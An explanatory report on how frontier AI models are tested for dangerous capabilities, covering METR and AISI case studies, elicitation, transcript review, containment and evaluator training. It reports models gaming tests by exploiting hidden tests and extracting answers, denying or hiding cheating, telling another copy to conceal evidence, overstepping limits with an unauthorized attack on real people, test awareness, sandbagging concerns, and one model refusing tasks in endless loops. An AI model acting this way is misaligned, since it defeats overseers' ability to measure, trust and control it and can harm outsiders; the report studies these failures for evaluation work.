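Anthropic handled this kind of uncertainty much as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) says the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, encouraged Anthropic to expand its evaluations with people.

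A trial with people shouldn't overrule a proxy when the threat is a model acting alone, or when an agent can now do the part that participants found difficult, as happened with the RAND challenges. In both cases, a test of the agent itself is more relevant.

Nobody can run a large trial for every new model, but developers could use occasional trials to learn how far gains on a proxy carry over into practice. If a ten-point gain on a written test had barely changed people's results in the laboratory, a further ten points would be less alarming. But that relationship might not hold for a model that can watch a novice work and correct mistakes as they happen, so developers should run a new trial when the way people use models changes, even if the scores have hardly moved.

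## Case reports from evaluations of frontier models

Trials with people are slow, so a developer with a launch date relies mostly on tests of the model alone. Reports by METR and AISI describe what outside evaluators concluded from such tests and how confident they were. Later tests sometimes show whether those conclusions were right.

### METR and the missing upper bound

In September 2024 METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that reasoned at length before answering. METR used one set of tasks to test autonomous work and another to test AI research. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR could not confidently say how capable the models might be with more work.

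The comparison helps in deciding whether to release a model, because a model no better than one people can already use probably adds little danger. But an argument that a model can't do something dangerous needs an upper bound on its abilities, and METR didn't have one. The ranking could also have been wrong if METR's tools suited the older model better. Suppose an older model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and a new one in 30. If half of the new model's 70 failures come from easily fixed faults, such as badly formatted commands, fixing them could raise its score to as much as 65, well above the older model's.

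METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) defines elicitation as modifying the scaffolding to give an agent "the best shot" at the tasks. At the time, METR mostly elicited capabilities by improving the scaffold. This definition leaves out fine-tuning, which an attacker with the weights could also do.

The tested model may also differ from the released one. For METR's January 2025 report on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI provided an earlier checkpoint of o1 (a version saved during development) instead of the one it released. Even a reliable upper bound on the checkpoint's capabilities would not automatically have applied to the released model. Outside evaluators often have little choice about which version they test. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eleven reports from September 2024 to November 2025, eight of them partnerships with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and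 Qwen models, which anyone could download.

The tasks also limit how high a bound can go. The set that METR used for GPT-4o in 2024 had 77 tasks, the longest of which took people several hours. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, better elicitation can't show where its ability ends. METR (2026) describes a larger set of 228 tasks, including 31 that take at least eight hours. The larger set reduced the upper end of the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

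### GPT-5.6 Sol and three time horizons

METR used this larger set on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and answered a questionnaire about risks. This is better access than many outside evaluators get, but METR's list of what it received doesn't include fine-tuning.

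Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task prohibits. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

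| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (95% interval) | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | The model might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | No data remain for several informative long tasks |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | The estimate is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

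The estimates are so far apart because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds at half of eight-hour tasks, so its time horizon is eight hours, and its success rate drops by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles. If counting cheating as success raises its rate by 30 points at every length, the rate doesn't fall to 50% until the length has doubled three more times, so the time horizon becomes 64 hours.

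Leaving out the cheating runs can also bias the estimate. If Sol mostly cheated on tasks that were too hard for it, the remaining runs would make it look too capable. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, shows how little data were left. The other interval is misleading because it accounts for luck in the runs and the choice of tasks but not for METR's choice of how to count cheating. A decision maker who saw only "11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40" would reasonably think that 71 hours was very unlikely.

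METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also thought the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats. One remedy would be to close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and rerun the affected tasks, although a persistent model might find new loopholes.

A model that finds a loophole, such as a way to extract a hidden answer, hasn't shown that it can do the assigned engineering, but it has shown some skill at getting around restrictions. That skill would be relevant evidence for a threat model in which an AI system escapes its developer's control.

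METR based its conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

That conclusion is plausible, but a good measurement would have provided stronger evidence. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model was under review. A trend also can't reliably rule out a sudden jump, which is one of the main things a dangerous-capability evaluation should catch. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had reported that two new models substantially exceeded the previous trend in cyber tasks.

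OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. The two organizations informally understood that OpenAI would review it for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on information it hadn't made public. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

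In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) went further than METR, saying that Sol didn't reach even the High threshold for self-improvement. This agrees with METR's conclusion but isn't independent confirmation, because METR had relied partly on OpenAI's results. Sol's later failures on AISI's Zero Energy network fit the system card's claim that Sol couldn't attack hardened targets from start to finish on its own, but they are little evidence of whether it could automate AI research.

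### A simulated network attack, tested twice

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how quickly a result can go out of date. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

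A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the April checkpoint hadn't finished, in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Reports of GPT-5.5's result also differ. The Decoder, citing AISI's first results, reported 2 successes in 10 attempts, while AISI's May post gives 3 in 10. GPT-5.5's ranking against the April checkpoint would depend on which figure is used.

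The success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the newer checkpoint really was better. The improvement need not have been large, because small gains in reliability compound over a long attack. If the 32 steps were independent, a model that completed each one 96.3% of the time would finish the attack about 30% of the time. Raising its reliability to 98.4% per step would double that to about 60%.

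AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. No model had finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million, so with a limit of 10 million both checkpoints would probably have scored zero. The April checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer one had levelled off by then, so a larger budget might narrow the gap between the two. The increase from 3 to 6 successes probably came mostly from the model, but whether either checkpoint succeeded at all depended on the set-up.

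The set-up also made the attack easier than a real one, because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI therefore said in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI also warned against taking the failure on Cooling Tower as proof that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. The newer checkpoint's success a month later justified this caution.

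A developer that rated the April checkpoint and then released the newer one would have relied on an outdated test. AISI points out that capabilities can jump between versions of the same model, so evaluators should at least repeat their hardest tests on the version that people will use.

AISI keeps a simple scaffold and a low limit of 2.5 million tokens for its narrower cyber tasks, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes sense for tracking progress, since every model faces the same conditions. But it would be a mistake to use the resulting horizon in an inability argument, because an attacker wouldn't accept the same limit.

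AISI planned to build networks with active monitoring and defenses. Sperisen and colleagues agree that cyber tests now need active defenders, but point out that adding them makes the tests much more complex and expensive. It also makes the results depend on the defenders' skill. A newer model could appear more capable because AISI hired a weaker defense team, so evaluators would need to run older models against the same defenders.

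### Reading the transcripts

Some faults in a test don't show up in the score. In 2025 AISI examined 6,390 transcripts in which nine models from two unnamed developers each attempted 71 hacking challenges ten times. Its researchers read a sample of the failed runs, measured the length and composition of all the transcripts, and then used keywords and another AI model to search for particular problems.

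The worst problem involved a model that AISI called B4. About 30% of its transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered this refusal as its answer, the scaffold marked it wrong, and the model refused again. It submitted about 60,000 answers in 710 attempts. B4 never tried the tasks in these runs, but a reader who saw only the score would have counted the runs as evidence that it couldn't do them.

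After an initial attempt, three other models began saying that the task was impossible, asking for help, or telling the user what to do next. One sent a long farewell message thanking the user for taking part. Three models used a tool in fewer than three-quarters of their messages. AISI had set the reasoning models to think hard, but those from one developer hardly used their reasoning mode. AISI couldn't tell how many more tasks the models would have solved without these problems, because finding out would have required fixing them and rerunning the tasks.

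Using several methods was important. AISI had an AI model scan transcripts from ten unsolved and ten solved tasks, and it found almost no signs of refusal by B5, the second developer's newest model. The keyword search covered more transcripts and found a standard refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%.

The scans are cheap enough to use widely. Checking 90 transcripts of failed attempts for one type of problem cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 would cost roughly £2,100 at the same rate. However, AISI only spot-checked the scanner's labels and didn't scan the models' hidden reasoning. AISI recommends that evaluators look for evidence that their own test is broken and publish the results with the score. Requiring developers to do the same would be useful, because an outsider can't tell from a low score whether the model tried.

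AISI also needs transcripts to find false successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all its capability evaluations. The five models it tested came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. CyberScoop quotes AISI as finding that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to check what a model did, including its commands and their results, rather than rely on its own account.

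### Checking for sandbagging and test awareness

A model that cheats to get a higher score on a task probably isn't sandbagging on it. It could still hold back on another task, such as a question about weapons, where a high score might lead the developer to restrict it. Developers have started to check for sandbagging directly. OpenAI treats it as a research category in its Preparedness work, and had Apollo Research, an outside organization that studies deception by AI models, evaluate GPT-5.6 for its system card. The card also covers "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be tested or scored, during both evaluations and training.

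METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that knows it is being tested can behave differently, so its good behavior in tests is less informative about its behavior elsewhere. This awareness doesn't imply sandbagging, since a model might instead try harder, as students usually do in an exam.

Hiding a test from the model being tested is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, according to AISI's *Blog*. Removing words such as "evaluation" from the prompt is therefore unlikely to be enough to hide a test.

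OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids some of these clues by using real conversations. OpenAI takes past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, replaces the last reply with one from the new model, and labels any problems automatically. It used the same approach to predict misaligned behavior in ChatGPT and in its internal use. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own replies and compared the predicted rates of disallowed content with the real ones. They typically differed by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems.

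This is a good way to estimate how a model behaves in ordinary use, but it needs very large samples. OpenAI predicted that Sol would violate its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 replies would contain no violations about 92% of the time. The method is also poorly suited to finding hidden capabilities, because few ordinary users ask a model to do the things that dangerous-capability evaluations test. A model could behave well in these conversations and still underperform on a test of its hacking ability.

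Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning. OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought so that models are less likely to hide their intentions there, which METR found encouraging. Sol had cheated and concealed misbehavior, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR argued that because OpenAI had caught and reported these fairly obvious problems, it would probably also catch more serious ones, such as a model systematically seeking power.

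The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a developer that missed obvious misbehavior would be very unlikely to catch subtle misbehavior. But catching obvious cases is only limited evidence that a developer would catch models that try harder to hide, as the blue team in the auditing game discovered. AISI's finding that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning is another reason for caution. METR itself said it would worry more if future models showed much less bad behavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

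If METR's tests find no cheating in the next model, its developer may have fixed the problem, or the model may have become better at hiding it. METR says that evaluators can't tell which is true through ordinary pre-release testing and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Fine-tuning access would help with the narrower question of whether the model is hiding a capability, and evaluators could get that access without seeing how the developer monitors its models.

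### Containment as a cost of elicitation

AISI's tests have become more dangerous as they have become more realistic. In its 2025 transcript study, agents could visit only approved websites. By July 2026, AISI was running cyber tests with open internet access and without the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Developers allow this combination for AISI as a trusted tester, but not for the public.

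AISI's agents acted against real people under those conditions. The institute's security monitoring flagged the problem on the morning of July 28. It later investigated why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorized attack.

Full elicitation can therefore cause some of the harm that evaluations are supposed to prevent. Evaluators need stronger containment as they get better at drawing out a dangerous ability, and they have to choose it before they know how capable the model is. Basing that choice on the previous model's score would be a mistake, because a new checkpoint can double the success rate in a month.

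Strong containment takes time and money that could otherwise go to testing. AISI published a benchmark in March 2026 that measures whether agents can break out of closed test environments, and in July it described using advanced models to look for faults in its own research platform. Smaller evaluators may be unable to do all this. They can still test models with full permissions, which leaves outsiders bearing much of the risk, or they can restrict permissions and get scores that may be too low.

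Evaluators can reduce this burden by giving live access only to the tests that need it. If 60 of 70 hacking challenges need nothing beyond the target machine, evaluators can run those offline and save the strongest containment and closest human supervision for the other ten. They can also simulate outside systems. AISI did this in September and found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A simulation leaves out much of the real internet, and a model may recognize it as a test, but a mistake there doesn't harm anyone outside the test.

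Some tests will still be too dangerous to run realistically. Evaluators should then report the restrictions along with the score, and the developer should leave a wider safety margin. A low score from a model tested without internet access is weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability if customers will be able to connect it to the internet on the day of release.

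## How evaluators learn this judgment and how much can be written down

AISI had to use judgment when it decided not to draw strong conclusions from Claude Mythos Preview's failure on a simulated industrial attack. People may learn to make such decisions mainly by working at AISI, METR or a leading developer, because few other organizations get early access to the strongest models or have thousands of failed runs to study. The evidence for this is mostly evaluators' accounts of their own work, which don't compare experienced staff with newcomers on the same model. Organizations that specialize in testing models also have some interest in presenting their skill as rare.

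### What evaluators say about their work

The UK AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft". It says that methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, which makes it hard to build on earlier lessons. In 2025 its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardizing how the institute runs elicitation experiments. The team's checklist covers much of the science, and a working group handles the more intuitive parts.

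METR's categories of failure also came from practice. Its staff had noticed which failures seemed to go away with a little more work and which didn't. In METR's examples of easily fixed failures, one model claims it can't use the internet when it can, another does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish it, and a third fetches web pages with typed commands although it has a browser. Someone new to the work could mistake any of these for a lack of ability.

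Government evaluators get a lot of this practice. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, report that the institute tested 16 models in its first year and spent thousands of hours building the tests.

Not all staff arrive with this experience. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. A 25-year-old computer scientist who had studied at Harvard led the red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. His case suggests that people can get good at this work quickly, though it doesn't show how much he learned at the institute and how much he already knew.

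### How the work could teach judgment

Evaluators learn which failures have easy fixes most directly by trying to fix them. Suppose a model stops a hacking task after ten minutes and writes that it lacks permission. A new evaluator records a failure. A colleague adds one sentence to the instructions, and the model finishes the task. After a few dozen cases like this, the new evaluator should be quicker to suspect the instructions. Reading transcripts alone would teach much less, because the evaluator would never find out which guesses were right.

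An evaluator's access to a model determines which fixes they can try. Evaluators with a helpful-only model can check whether refusals caused a low score, and those who can fine-tune the model can check whether a little training removes a bad habit. Evaluators with only the public product often have to guess. AISI also asks for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff who have the most experience evaluating the model. They can explain which elicitation techniques work and share the company's own results, which AISI uses to calibrate its tests.

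Evaluators get a sense of what to expect by testing a series of models. AISI periodically runs its automated tests on public models so that it can compare new models with them. OpenAI's staff had a similar basis for comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low score on puzzle games made them suspect the settings.

Specialists know things that AI researchers usually don't. If a model's laboratory plan leaves out a step, a biologist can say whether any trained technician would supply it without thinking or whether most people fail at it. AISI says that detailed risk modeling often requires highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might take them. A government institute can work with security agencies that hold this information, but a university laboratory usually can't.

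Evaluators have the most trouble finding out about their own mistakes. Under the approach AISI described in 2024, it runs quick automated tests first and more intensive ones if the results are concerning or surprising. Suppose it runs quick tests in 100 cases, 20 look concerning, and further testing confirms 15 of them. The evaluators see that they were right about three-quarters of the cases they flagged. If 8 of the other 80 were also dangerous, they never find out, because nobody tests those cases again. Running the full tests on ten of those 80, chosen at random, would give them about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 8. AISI considers it an open question how well its lighter tests predict the results of heavier ones.

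Experience without this kind of correction may only make people more confident. The blue team in the auditing game could learn that it had cleared a sandbagging model, because the red team knew which models were sandbagging, but evaluators of a real model usually have nobody to ask.

### What other researchers already know

Much of the work is ordinary experimental research. An alignment researcher who has trained models and run controlled experiments already knows how to measure a baseline, run a pilot, keep test questions out of the training data and calculate a confidence interval. They can probably also build a scaffold or repair a broken test environment. Learning the rest probably takes more than a few days, but a good researcher from a neighboring field could plausibly become useful within months.

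Knowledge of threats carries over much less. Someone who studies how models represent ideas internally has no particular reason to know how attackers move through a company network or why amateur laboratory work fails.

A sense of which failures are fixable doesn't carry over automatically either, but METR's guidelines suggest that people can teach part of it. Spotting a spurious bad habit shouldn't require special expertise, and METR thinks even GPT-4, a 2023 model, could learn to identify examples with high accuracy. If so, recognizing a familiar bad habit takes little more than a good list. It is harder to notice a habit that isn't on the list, or to predict whether a fix will cause problems on other tasks.

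Experience can also go out of date. In METR's 2024 lists, models often refuse, stop early or wait for approval, all of which make scores too low. By 2026, cheating by models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could make scores too high. An evaluator who learned on older models might be very good at judging refusals but slow to question a success.

### How much people can write down

Besides knowledge that is hard to put into words, insiders have knowledge that is easy to write down but too dangerous to publish, and better written guidance won't change that. A government evaluator may know exactly which step of an attack most groups fail at and be unable to tell anyone outside. Ilott and Leung say that AISI can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. AISI also divides its staff into groups with different access and shares information only with those who need it, so even colleagues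 may not learn from one another's cases.

AISI writes down much of the rest. Before it starts work on a new model, it documents and approves the experiments and a draft report of the results. This saves time when a release is close and gives senior researchers and outside advisers a chance to object. The plan includes guidelines for elicitation but leaves out the final prompts, tool setups and model settings, which staff choose once they have access. This division seems about right, because evaluators can decide in advance how to search for better performance, but what works depends on the model.

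Outsiders can also use many of AISI's tools. Inspect is its open-source software for running evaluations. By late 2024 other governments and some leading developers were using it, and AISI had released dozens of ready-made tests for it. AISI has since added Inspect Scout and Transect, which help people analyze transcripts, and optstop, which stops running a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. In June 2026 it released an engineering playbook that made public parts of the software behind its own evaluations. These tools make suspicious runs easier to find, but someone still has to decide whether the model could have done the task.

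Outside evaluators also have better models to practice on. In 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune models like these and test them as often as they like, which many outside evaluators can't do with closed models.

The hacking contests that Palisade Research helped run are the best evidence that outsiders can match or beat an established team. But players in a hacking contest find out almost immediately whether an attempt worked, so a newcomer can learn from hundreds of attempts. In biology, it may take weeks of laboratory work to check whether a model's advice was any good. Newcomers are therefore more likely to catch up in cybersecurity than in biology, even if the tools and checklists are equally good in both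 fields.

### The risks of a small circle

If a few organizations train most evaluators, those evaluators may all miss the same things. Suppose three teams test a model, and each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But suppose they learned the same methods, and those methods can't reveal 20% of dangerous abilities. Each team could still miss 30% overall, but all three would miss it about 20% of the time. Adding a fourth team with the same training would hardly help.

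Relying on developers for advice can have a similar effect. If AISI gets a much lower score than the company did, the comparison will probably reveal a fault in AISI's setup. But if the company also under-elicited the model, the two scores will agree and both will be too low. Evaluators could reduce this risk by recording their own estimate before they see the company's results. They would still depend on the company for access, and The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers aren't told how companies train the top models.

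People can, and perhaps do, move between these organizations. AISI pays employees below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". When they leave, they take any knowledge they haven't written down with them, possibly to a developer. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and co-founder, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest.

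Staff exchanges spread knowledge between institutes, and the 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes provided for them. But institutes that already work closely together are unlikely to discover a shared blind spot by exchanging staff. People who learned elsewhere, such as the winners of a hacking contest, would be more likely to expose it. AISI took a step in this direction in 2024, when it offered bounties for new evaluations and scaffolds.

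### What developers explain about their elicitation

Outsiders can learn from developers only if developers explain what they do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. One criterion is whether the company justifies its claim that its elicitation is thorough enough to match what attackers could do. Two more researchers then checked all the scores for consistency.

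| Score for justifying elicitation | Companies |
|---|---|
| 90% | OpenAI |
| 75% | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| 25% | Amazon |
| 0% | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The median score for elicitation is 37.5%, compared with 18% for the frameworks as a whole, so companies explain elicitation better than most things. But xAI scored zero even though it develops frontier models, so working with such models evidently isn't enough to make a company explain its methods.

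The scores are weak evidence of who is good at elicitation. Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than tests, and a company could describe excellent methods but apply them badly, or do careful work and publish almost nothing about it. The scoring also involved judgment, and the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for a 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

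Even the best frameworks leave a lot out, judging by their scores on related criteria. OpenAI scored only 25% for explaining how it allows for improvements made after training, and no company scored above 25% for having outsiders examine its evaluation protocols. A reader can learn from OpenAI's framework which techniques it uses, but would struggle to judge whether it has used enough of them.

### What academic papers leave out

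In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited a much larger group of evaluators, most of whom presumably never worked at METR or a government institute. They searched 112,303 records of papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

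DeepSeek V4 Flash, an AI model, extracted the information from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. The two researchers coded a sample themselves to check the AI's more subjective judgments. An AI model settled their disagreements under the direction of one of them, so the check wasn't entirely human.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best available ones on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because most papers don't include test dates and Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a usable date, the median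 gap was only 3.52 points.

The papers also left out most of what a reader would need to judge the elicitation. These figures come from the papers whose full text was readable.

| What the paper reported | Share of papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every relevant setting | 1.2% |

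Even so, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of about the model tested. A policymaker who read that "AI" fails at some task might not realize that the result came from an old model with its reasoning mode off.

The audit can't show whether people outside the specialist organizations lack the skill, because lack of money, slow publication or a habit of leaving out details could also explain its findings. Many of these researchers probably wanted to know how an ordinary chatbot performs and had no reason to look for a model's best performance. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests with better models or settings. They found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones.

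The evidence on whether written standards help is mixed. Medicine has several reporting guidelines for AI studies, and 28% of its papers gave the date of their tests, compared with 5% in coding. An earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found dates in 50.9%. But 2.4% of coding papers reported every relevant setting, compared with 1.3% of medical papers. Authors may simply report what their field expects. If so, a well-enforced checklist could change a lot.

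Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. It would help a reader notice that a paper had tested a weak model without tools. Such shortfalls matter because even small ones compound. If nine choices each preserved 90% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, only 39% would remain. But a researcher could complete the checklist correctly and still not know which of the nine choices to fix first.

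### Ways to practice and get feedback

Practice teaches the most when someone knows the right answer or can soon find it out. A trainee could take an open-weight model, read its failed runs on a set of harmless tasks, write down the probability that a day's work would fix each failure, and then try the fixes. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a fixed failure as 1 and an unfixed one as 0. Lower scores are better. If the trainee says 80% for 30 failures and fixes only 15, their score is 0.34, whereas saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

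The trainee may also miss a fix that exists. A second person should therefore work on at least some of the failures that seem real, preferably someone who learned the job elsewhere. METR's suggestion that another team try to beat a finished result serves the same purpose. That check would be even more useful if the first team wrote down beforehand how much improvement it expected.

Trainees can practice elicitation on password-locked models, where the hidden ability is known in advance. One person locks an ability in a small open model, and another tries to recover it. The exercise should include some unlocked models, because trainees who know that every model has a hidden ability won't learn to avoid false alarms. METR recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model to check whether the score is reasonable, which would catch many ordinary mistakes before evaluators test a new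 model.

A team can check whether its members share a standard by having two of them label the same failures independently. Suppose each calls half of 100 failures spurious, and their labels match on 70. Chance alone would produce about 50 matches, so they got only 20 of the 50 possible matches above chance, or 40%. A team with agreement this low would need clearer definitions before relying on anyone's labels.

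Knowledge of threats is harder to practice alone. When a threat model involves a novice, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. A trainee could write the prompts they think a novice would use, then compare them with the real ones. When the threat model involves an expert attacker, the trainee could predict which step of a harmless but realistic exercise a model would fail at, then have a specialist explain what they missed.

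The same exercises could test whether experience at a specialist organization makes people better at this work. Researchers could give experienced evaluators and capable outsiders the same tools, checklist and locked models, then compare how often each group recovered the hidden ability. If the experienced group succeeded 80% of the time and the outsiders 50%, a trial with one model per person would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Forty experienced evaluators would be a large share of AISI's staff, but giving each person several models would reduce the number needed.
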